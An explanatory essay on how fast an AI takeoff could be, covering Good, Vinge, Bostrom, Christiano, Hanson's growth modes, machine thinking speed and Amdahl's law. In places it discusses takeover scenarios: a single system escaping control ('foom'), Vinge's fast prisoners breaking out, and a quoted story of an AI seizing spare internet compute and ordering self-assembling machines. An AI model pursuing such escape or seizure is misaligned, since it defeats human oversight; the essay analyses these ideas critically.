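# How fast could a standalone artificial intelligence take off, and could it happen overnight?

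## What is a takeoff, and how fast is fast?

An artificial intelligence takeoff is the transition from AI at about human level to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Its speed is measured by the calendar time it takes. A hard takeoff takes hours or days ("overnight"), while a soft takeoff takes years or longer. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so claims about its speed rest on argument, analogy and the extrapolation of trends.

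### Good's argument

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann said that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it might build machines more complex than themselves, a process that could become "explosive". Two years later, Alan Turing thought that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces both remarks and credits the first real statement of the runaway process to a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

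Good kept returning to the thought. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has three steps:

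1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good only implied that the better machines would design still better ones, and so on. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that covers any case where AI does part or all of the work of making better AI, which then does that work better. "Intelligence explosion" has since come to have a somewhat more measurable meaning, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

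The three steps don't specify how much better each successor is or how long it takes to design, which could be an afternoon or thirty years. Good did think it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but it was about when the explosion would start, so its failure is no evidence about how long one would last.

### Vinge's routes and the standalone machine

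Good wrote about machines only. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, widened the field. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
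- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

He called the moment of arrival the Singularity, compared it to the rise of humans among the animals, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good's date, these dates refer to the start of the event. He was vaguer about its length, but he expected it to go faster than any earlier technical revolution and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards.

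In a later, undated interview with Richard Marshall, Vinge listed five routes: artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification through interfaces, biomedical enhancement, the internet combined with humanity, and "Digital Gaia", in which the world's embedded microprocessors together become a superhuman being. He had mentioned the fifth only in passing in the 1993 essay.

In the pure machine route, no human brain forms part of the resulting mind. This affects speed because a superhuman being assembled from people, or from people with implants, still contains parts that think at the pace of neurons, and improving people biologically means waiting for their bodies to respond. Vinge told Marshall that non-biological materials would probably allow much faster and much larger minds. He also valued the human-centred routes because they gave people a way to guide the transition. He thought the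 internet route could plausibly be a soft takeoff, while the others could be soft or hard, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race. He expected all the routes to mix in practice, so the standalone case is partly an idealisation.

"Standalone AI" means machine intelligence that arises in computers alone. For much of the idea's history, the phrase would have suggested a single computer, like the machine in Good's argument that designs its successor. Today it more naturally suggests a data centre, a building full of processors where a company runs many copies of the same AI system at once, each working on a different task or all on one. The copies may exchange messages and use the internet, so a standalone AI need not be offline. Good partly foresaw this arrangement. According to the excerpts from his paper in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he thought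 an ultraintelligent machine would need "ultraparallel" hardware, even though computer circuits were already expected to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain.

Four technical terms come up often in arguments about takeoff speed. Training uses data to adjust a model's many internal numbers until it performs well. Running a model means using it after training, whether to answer a question or to do a month of programming. Compute is the hardware used to train, test and run AI systems, and the operations that hardware performs. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability.

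The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define "effective compute" as compute times the quality of the algorithms. A laboratory that doubles its hardware and also finds a method that needs half as many operations for the same result has four times the effective compute. The better method requires no additional chips, which is why the fastest takeoff scenarios rely on software.

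### The start, the end and the clock

To time a takeoff one needs a start, an end and something to count in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied all of them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and stops at what he called strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The clock runs in ordinary physical time. Along the way, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* describes his model, the machine passes a "crossover", beyond which its own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of others does, and later a point at which one system matches all of human civilisation. (Bostrom also wrote an equation for the rate of improvement, which belongs with the mechanics of a one-night takeoff.)

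It is often unclear exactly when a takeoff starts or ends. Machines do not reach human level in everything at once, so a program may be far better than people at chess or arithmetic but far worse at running a laboratory. Bostrom's end point is also much more demanding than beating the best individual experts. An AI might beat those experts in March and reach Bostrom's end point six years later, so two people who agree on every event could still report takeoffs of very different lengths.

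People can also define the start of a takeoff differently. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it. This definition puts the start earlier, which makes the takeoff they seem to predict longer.

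Some writers would measure takeoff in something other than physical time. Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, includes Tobias Baumann's proposal to measure how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a growing share of economic activity, possibly in "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. The catalogue also records the view that the best unit is the amount of work needed to make the systems safe. Such units may suit a policymaker better than hours do, but whether a takeoff could happen overnight can only be answered in physical time.

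### Three yardsticks compared

Three definitions have shaped most of the debate. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, distinguished hard takeoff from soft. Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. His test is now a common reference point in arguments about gradual progress.

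| Yardstick | What it measures | Fast | In between | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Length of the whole transition | Hard: "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors" | No class | Soft: years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Minutes to days | Months to years | Decades to centuries |
| Christiano, 2018 | Order in which world output doubles | Output doubles within one year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period | No class | A complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling |

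A hundred hours is a little over four days, so Vinge's hard takeoff falls within Bostrom's fast class. But a five-year takeoff is soft for Vinge and only moderate for Bostrom. A three-month takeoff has no name in Vinge's scheme and is moderate in Bostrom's, but it counts as hard on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, because the definition there covers minutes, days or months. Vinge's slides give no calculation for the 100-hour figure, and the work they list beside it is fiction, Greg Bear's "Blood Music".

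Christiano's test instead compares one period of growth with the period before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied it to estimates of world output through history and found two apparent cases of fast growth. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less, though the records for that era are sparse. By the same test, the Industrial Revolution was slow. A change that took a thousand years can therefore count as fast if earlier growth was much slower.

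Barnett also points out in his catalogue that world output might never double within a single year, which would be neither a fast nor a slow takeoff under this definition.

Different measures of takeoff speed can diverge widely. Suppose that a developer completes the first roughly human-level AI system on 1 January 2031, and that by the end of 2033 its successors exceed the combined intellect of humanity. Meanwhile, building factories and power lines and getting permits still takes nearly as long as before. World output grows by 3% in 2030, 4% in 2031, 6% in 2032 and 10% in 2033. Then the physical economy starts using the AI systems' designs, and output doubles during 2034.

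On Bostrom's scale this is a moderate takeoff, since it took three years. Vinge would have called it soft. By Christiano's test it is fast, because output rose by only about a quarter in the four years before it doubled in a single year. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the more general point that if AI has little economic effect until it is nearly transformative, output can grow fast even when the technology progresses slowly.

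The reverse can happen too. If weaker AI systems doubled world output between 2030 and 2034, and a machine then went from human level to strong superintelligence over one weekend in 2035, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test but fast by Bostrom's. It would also be fast by Vinge's 100-hour standard, although a four-year boom fits badly with his phrase "without obvious precursors". A forecast of slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is about how much the world will already have changed when the most powerful systems arrive, so it does not rule out an overnight takeoff.

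The compute-centric slides distinguish two speeds that differ in these examples. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, and impact takeoff speed is how quickly its effect on the world grows over the same period. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by its impact, specifically by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields.

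In her account of the classic "fast" view, software improvement yields vastly superhuman AI within months, during which physical technology hardly changes, and centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or days. A takeoff that needs months to get from automated research to superintelligence would be startling by any historical standard, but it is much slower than Vinge's hard takeoff. Many people who now argue for a fast takeoff are not claiming that it would happen overnight.

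### Start date, smoothness and number of projects

People can confuse the speed of a takeoff with three of its other properties, most often its start date. Cotra separates speed from start date by supposing that scientific thinking is fully automated in 2028. One person then expects technology centuries ahead within months, another expects an unrecognisable world after some years, and a sceptic expects research to speed up modestly or keep its old pace. All of them have "short timelines", even though they disagree about speed. She adds that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect a later start. That correlation doesn't justify inferring one belief from the other.

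A takeoff's smoothness is separate from its speed. Barnett's catalogue calls a takeoff continuous if AI follows roughly the path that one would have predicted by extrapolating past progress. Such a path can still be very steep. A capability that doubles every ten hours grows about a thousandfold in 100 hours without a single jump. A takeoff can also begin with a sudden leap and still be slow, if the machine that makes the leap then stalls for twenty years. In many discussions "slow" came to mean "smooth", which blurred the distinction. One post is titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, and a commenter there was tempted to speak of "long duration" and "short duration" instead. Christiano's case for gradual progress addresses the separate question of whether progress is likely to be smooth.

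The remaining property is how many projects take part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a single system that improves itself until the rest of the world can no longer control it, a scenario nicknamed "foom". The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project or small group of projects was likely to pull so far ahead of everyone else. Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months, and Barnett, in his catalogue, corrects the common description of Hanson's view as "slow". Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether growth would be concentrated in one place. A takeoff spread over a thousand companies could in principle be quicker than one inside a single laboratory, and a lone project with no serious rival could take decades.

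## What does the speed of biological evolution tell us?

Vinge's main argument for a very fast transition was an analogy with evolution. In 1993 he wrote that animals can adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection can test a new variant only by whether it survives in the world. People can simulate that test in their heads, so they can solve many problems "thousands of times faster". Vinge expected computers to run these simulations much faster still, and the result to differ from the human past as radically as people differ from the lower animals. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the first days or months afterwards.

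### How long a mutation takes to spread

Vinge gave no calculation for "thousands", but population genetics offers a rough check. Suppose that each copy of a mutated gene gives its carrier a slightly larger number of surviving children, larger by a fraction s. If p is the share of all copies of the gene that have the mutation, p rises by about s × p × (1 − p) in each generation. The rise is slow while the mutation is rare, fastest when half the copies have it, and slow again near the end. A population of N people has 2N copies of the gene, since everyone inherits one from each parent. To get from a single copy to nearly all of them, the mutation needs about

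(2/s) × ln(2N) generations,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01) and a population of 10,000, this comes to 200 × 9.9, or about 2,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 50,000 years.

The formula assumes that people mate at random, that the population stays the same size and that the mutation stays equally useful throughout. It also assumes that the mutation isn't lost by chance in its first few generations, but a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of lasting. Those that last have usually had a lucky start, so they spread in somewhat less time than the formula gives. Many mutations can also spread through a population at once, so improvements can arrive less than 50,000 years apart even if each one takes that long to spread.

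A person who took 25 years to invent warm clothing would be 2,000 times faster than a mutation for thicker fur, which agrees with Vinge's "thousands". Someone who invented it in an afternoon would be about a hundred million times faster. Neither comparison is quite fair, because both count the time the mutation takes to spread to everybody but not the time the idea takes to spread beyond its inventor.

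We can't infer from the history of life how much faster a machine would be than a person. That depends on how fast machines can think and how much of the work has to wait for the physical world. Suppose we assume that a machine beats a person by the same factor that a person beats evolution. If evolution takes 50,000 years and a person takes 25, that factor is 2,000, and the machine would need four and a half days, close to Vinge's 100 hours for a hard takeoff. But this result depends entirely on the choice of 25 years. If the person needs only an afternoon, the same calculation gives about a tenth of a millisecond.

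Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

### Fast thinkers, slow history

The early history of our own species fits the analogy poorly. *Homo sapiens* has existed for perhaps 300,000 years. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, the last 10,000 years make up about 3% of that time, and the lasting moves to settled life, farming, inequality, warfare, cities and states began only between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. For most of the earlier 97%, people could presumably imagine what would happen if they tried something new, yet they changed their surroundings slowly.

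The need to accumulate knowledge explains the change of pace better than a late genetic improvement does. The genetic explanation is unconvincing because, by the formula above, even a mutation with a 10% advantage would need about 5,000 years to spread through a population of 10,000, and farming began in several parts of the world that had little contact with one another. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, describe how the Central Inuit of the Arctic depended on skills such as curing caribou skins, making thread and needles, cutting and stitching clothes, building snow houses and carving soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. One person, however clever, probably could not have worked all of this out in a first winter.

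The pace of human progress has depended on what groups could discover, keep and teach, as well as on how quickly individuals could think. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would not necessarily make a thousand years of progress in a year.

### The short step from apes to people

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the evolution of our ancestors shows no sign of diminishing returns. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but thinks a more careful one would lead to roughly the same conclusion.

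His evidence from brain size is more specific. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the abilities humans gained over some five million years did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware. The human brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking using 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking brought little further benefit, brains should then have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, which suggests that better ways of thinking made extra brain tissue more valuable.

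Natural selection greatly improved brains even though the pressure it applied was external, roughly constant and very inefficient. Yudkowsky argues that an AI redesigning itself would improve along the same kind of curve, but at a speed that depended on how capable it already was. He infers that such an AI would either get stuck without outside help or improve rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

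This argument is about the shape of a curve, and it is rather loose. The most impressive gains all come from a single species, and Yudkowsky grants that a fourfold increase in brain size is little guide to quantities. He also notes that the evidence is biased, because on planets where intelligence failed to evolve, nobody is there to record how hard it was. In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic suggests that brains grew through sexual selection, as a display to attract mates, in which case their growth would be poor evidence of how useful thinking was. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish how long a takeoff would take. Yudkowsky wrote that superintelligence might arrive months or years, or days or seconds, after sustained self-improvement begins.

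Christiano replies that evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because chimpanzees did not survive mainly through these abilities. It would therefore not be surprising if a simple change made a chimpanzee far better at them. Richard Ngo, who quotes the reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". Similarly, an orchard keeper who breeds apples for colour for fifty years and then starts breeding for sweetness may get much sweeter apples within a few seasons, mostly because sweetness had been neglected until then. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so Christiano thinks they should pick up the easy gains as they go.

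The reply explains why evolution went so long without making such a large gain, but the gain was still large. A fairly modest set of biological changes turned an animal that could not count to forty into one that built rockets, so improvements of that size are possible. The disagreement is over whether AI developers could also miss such an improvement for a long time and then stumble on it.

One reason to doubt that AIs would repeat humanity's sudden rise is the data they learn from. Evolution produced brains that learned much faster than genes could change, and AI training might likewise produce a system that learns much faster than the training process itself. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* considers this analogy and concludes that humanity's sudden rise happened "for evolution-specific reasons". One difference is that our ancestors had to invent language and build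 up a body of knowledge from nothing, whereas a language model learns from a vast quantity of text that already contains much of that knowledge.

### How much was culture?

The slow start of human history also supports a different objection, that most of the gap between apes and people comes from culture. This fits Hanson's view in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry had. Many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and inventions build on earlier ones, as the steam engine did on gears and the railway did on the steam engine. If the human advantage comes mostly from this kind of accumulation, building a brain somewhat better than a human one would not bring a second leap of the same size.

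In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky raises the objection without crediting it to anyone, then argues both sides over several rounds. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people communicate much better, so the Moon landing makes a single human brain look more capable than it is. On the other hand, chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Communication and individual intelligence were both necessary, so it is hard to divide the credit between them.

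The harder question is whether culture was a one-time gain, since a species that can already pass on what it learns can't cross that threshold again. Yudkowsky answers that people may have only just crossed it. They need years to teach a skill that a machine could copy in full, and nobody can duplicate Einstein a thousand times. He acknowledges that the first 1% of the ability to share knowledge might be worth more than the other 99%, but he counters that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, long after people had crossed the supposed threshold.

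He accepts that our ancestors crossed some thresholds but finds it very hard to believe that every important one is in the past. That seems reasonable, though it is a judgement about what is possible, not a measurement. The objection from culture still weakens the inference from brain size, because a fourfold increase in brain size does not by itself explain everything that billions of people have since learned from one another.

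### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) quantified the historical speed-ups in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He asked whether a few long periods of steady exponential growth could describe estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model in the May 2000 revision has three economic "modes", and he adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

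| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | Unknown |
| Hunting and foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

The surprisingly late date for industry comes from how Hanson combined the modes. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The smaller a is, the more gradual the switch. The best fit was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for the change to industry. By this fit, the world economy was still in the middle of a long transition to industry and was doubling about every 15 years.

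If another mode sped growth up by one of the same three factors, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision is misleading because the series has 54 data points but only two changes from one economic mode to another, and the third factor in the calculation comes from animal brains. For the period before 10,000 BC, the series relies on two population estimates. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, the sum of four exponential modes, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The simpler model gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

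Hanson tested both models by leaving out the data after 1900 and forecasting growth over the twentieth century. Output rose by a factor of 37, compared with forecasts of 35 from the simpler model and 22 from the model behind the two-week figure. His preferred model did no better on dates, since by one way of counting it put the next mode in 1976 or 1996.

His main estimate also changed. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list that June. In the December 2000 version of his paper, the estimate had shrunk again, and he wrote in the abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

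Other writers doubt that there were separate modes at all. The post *Hyperbolic growth* describes a gradual acceleration, in which world output, starting from AD 0, took 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, likewise describes an economy that on average has doubled faster the bigger it has become. But the next two entries in the post's list, which are its last, are 20 years and more than 20 years, so the acceleration seems to have stopped around 1975. Hanson also fitted a smooth curve of this accelerating type, but it fitted worse than his modes and implied that world output would become infinite in 2004.

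The data may not be good enough to settle the matter. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a growth model conceded that, with data this bad, "fancy math" might give no more insight than verbal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight forecasts should give to long-run trends. Yudkowsky, who expects something faster than Hanson does, thinks anyone who extrapolates a doubling time of a month to a year for the next growth mode claims "to know too much".

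Even if the two-week figure is right, it is far from an overnight takeoff, because an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows by about 1.4% in an eight-hour night. Hanson sketched a scenario in which the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047 the economy would be growing by a larger factor than in all the time from two million BC to 2040. This six-year transition would be soft by Vinge's definition, although no economy has ever gone through anything like it.

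### A different precedent

In 2005 Vinge still thought that the rise of humankind was "perhaps" the closest analogy in the history of life. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) instead preferred the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex new forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. If most of his routes succeeded, many varieties of mind could appear, and he wondered whether the first to arrive would block the others.

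The Cambrian explosion was "sudden" only by the standards of geology, since it went on for millions of years. Vinge thought that the coming era could see as much variety and change in decades. That would be a speed-up of very roughly a hundred thousand times, and it would still take longer than a human childhood. (He was describing a whole era, so he may have expected the first superhuman machine to arrive much more abruptly.)

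Growth in the history of life and of the economy has more than once sped up by a factor of a hundred or more, which is a good reason not to assume that progress must keep its present pace. But to estimate how long a takeoff would last, we also need to know how much work it requires. If getting from a human-level machine to superintelligence would take ten years of human research, speeding up all of that research a thousandfold would finish it in under four days. If it would take a thousand years of research, the same speed-up would finish it in a year. We can't learn from fossil or economic records how much research is needed, because nothing has yet made that transition.

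## How much faster than people could a machine think and change the world?

Besides solving problems faster than natural selection, people have changed the surroundings of other species faster than those species could evolve a response. Dutch sailors landed on Mauritius in 1598, and within about a century the dodo was extinct, partly because rats and pigs from the ships ate its eggs. A useful mutation can take tens of thousands of years to spread, so the birds had no time to evolve a defence. If a machine outpaced us by as much as we outpace evolution, it might change our surroundings before we could respond.

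People can adapt to a new danger faster than dodos could, because they learn in days or years rather than evolving over thousands of generations. Some species have also evolved fast enough to survive what we do to them. Bacteria can divide in under an hour, and several kinds became resistant to antibiotics within a few years of the drugs' first use. The sailors who reached the dodos needed ships as well as brains. To drive us extinct as we did the dodo, a machine would have to act on the physical world faster than people could react, and fast thinking alone doesn't guarantee that.

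### Switching speed and thinking speed

The usual argument for very fast machine thought starts with hardware. A neuron can fire up to a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch billions of times a second, so the chip is roughly ten million times faster. In 1993 Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. He called a mind of this kind, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (Three weeks at that speed would hold more than 57,000 years of thought.)

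How fast a machine thinks depends on both how fast its circuits switch and how many steps have to happen one after another. The brain has about 86 billion neurons working at the same time, so it can recognise a face after a few dozen firings in a row. A chip has far fewer circuits than a calculation like this has parts, so it has to do in sequence much of what a brain does all at once.

Language models show how large this effect is. A model normally writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer fetches many of the model's internal numbers from memory and calculates with them. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of these numbers per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If a chip runs at two billion cycles a second and the model produces 50 tokens a second, each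 token takes 40 million cycles. A person who speaks 150 words a minute has time for only about 80 firings of a fast neuron per word. So although the chip switches ten million times faster than the neuron fires, the model produces words only fifteen times faster than the person speaks.

The advantage also depends on how much hardware there is. Vinge noted that a human-equivalent mind might run on a computer much weaker than a brain, but would then be "literally slow". At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

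### How fast the models of 2026 write

We can measure how fast a model produces text. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, and about 2.5 times that in its "fast mode". DeepSeek V4 Pro produces 78.1 tokens a second. The fastest of the three, OpenAI's small model for programmers, GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised hardware, according to *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026).

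For comparison, adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute and type at roughly 40. A thousand tokens of code is about a hundred short lines, which many programmers would consider a decent day's finished work.

| Model | Words per minute | Compared with reading | Compared with typing | Time for 1,000 tokens of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,400 | 10 times | 60 times | 19 seconds |
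| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,500 | 15 times | 90 times | 13 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 5,900 | 25 times | 150 times | 8 seconds |
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark | 45,000 | 190 times | 1,100 times | 1 second |

The last column overstates the gap. Programmers spend most of the day reading, planning and testing, and models likewise use many tokens on reasoning that never appears in the finished program. Typing speed also greatly understates how fast people think.

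The time taken to finish a whole task is a fairer measure. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, at its "Max" setting, took 19.1 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 12.5 minutes for similar models. It typically spent more than three minutes thinking before starting its answer. The model would be about 25 times faster than a person who needed eight hours for such a task, but only about three times faster than a person who needed one hour.

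Higher speed also means a higher price or lower quality. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of a slower model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that an earlier Claude model's fast mode cost six times the normal price. Models also don't necessarily get faster as they get better. Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Reasoning)* gives 46.8 tokens a second for a Claude model from November 2025, so Opus 5 is only about 13% faster, though much more capable. A company could have prioritized speed more, and might do so if it wanted an AI to finish a long research project quickly. But no leading model of 2026 is close to a million times human speed.

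### What one night would hold

A machine that thought at a constant 10 times human speed would do the equivalent of 5 days of continuous human thought in a 12-hour night. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do 500 days' worth, or about 1.4 years. At 1,000,000 times, it would do about 1,370 years' worth.

A machine doesn't need to eat or sleep, so it would get somewhat more done than this suggests. A person with an ordinary job works about 2,000 hours a year, so a machine at 1,000 times human speed would do six working years' worth of work in the night, and one at a million times human speed would do 6,000.

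Even the largest of these figures is small compared with what people do together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that the world has roughly ten million working researchers. A single mind at a million times human speed would do 12 million hours of thinking in a 12-hour night, and ten million researchers working at the same time would match that in 72 minutes. The single mind would have the advantage of remembering everything it had worked out and never having to explain it to a colleague. But the comparison suggests that an overnight takeoff would need either many such minds or minds much better than ours.

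A data centre can also get more thinking done by running more copies of the AI. A thousand copies at human speed do 500 days of thinking in a 12-hour night, but no single copy thinks for more than 12 hours. That works for checking a thousand separate calculations, but helps much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

The Forethought researchers' model of technological progress includes this loss and the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field matures. In the model, research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a hundred years of progress in that time. A very large increase in thinking therefore produces a much smaller increase in progress, even before counting the time spent waiting for experiments.

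### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on computers that divide their work among many processors. Some parts of a program can't be divided, and however many processors one adds, those parts take as long as before. The same reasoning applies to any job in which only some of the steps get faster. If f is the share of the original time that stays fixed, and everything else becomes s times faster, then

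overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

As s grows without limit, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. If 5% of the work stays fixed, the whole job can go at most 20 times faster. A year-long project would then take at least 18 days, even if the thinking took no time.

To fit a year's work into half a day, the whole job must go 730 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the parts that can't be sped up would have to take less than 12 hours, or about 0.14% of the year. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person needs almost nine of those hours for thinking, which leaves at most about three and a quarter hours for everything else.

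This is how long a year's human work would take:

| Speed of thought | Nothing fixed | 0.1% fixed | 5% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 36.5 days | 36.8 days | 53 days |
| 1,000 times human | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours | 18.6 days |
| 1,000,000 times human | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 18.3 days |

In the last column, going from a thousand times human speed to a million times saves about eight hours. Beyond a certain point, how long the machine has to wait matters much more than how fast it thinks.

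Most projects that involve physical things have a large part that faster thinking can't shorten. A single two-week laboratory test in a year-long project limits the speed-up to 26 times. A modern computer chip spends around three months in the factory, so a one-year project that needs a new chip can go at most about four times faster with today's manufacturing. Biology can be slower still. If half the time it takes to develop a drug is spent waiting to see how patients respond, instant thinking would only halve the total.

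The law assumes that the job stays the same. A machine might find a way to skip the two-week test, or replace it with one that takes an afternoon. Whether it could do this often enough is the main question in an older argument about science.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to stories of overnight transformation in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He quotes one in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how proteins fold in a few more hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly imagines the first smarter-than-human AI appearing on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day.

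Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. The experiments that would produce them take days, months or years, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up when the scientist is smarter. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but researchers have to check them against the real system at the speed that system runs. Kelly expects AI to make science faster, but he denies that discoveries would be instant.

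The story he quotes supports his point better than he notices. It includes two days of waiting for a delivery, so even by the believers' own account the machine would take longer than one night.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, begins with discoveries that came surprisingly late. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight of one was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet microscopes good enough to show cells came only in the seventeenth century. If an invention can be possible for so long before anyone makes it, some discoveries within reach today may also mainly need someone to think of them. It is hard to judge how many, because we can only list the discoveries that people eventually made.

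The reply also argues that a cleverer mind needs less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only six by seven pixels. But they had seen pictures of him before, and only had to pick him out from the faces they already knew. The study shows that people can infer a lot from a little evidence when they already know a great deal. That is less encouraging for understanding ageing, where much of the background knowledge is missing.

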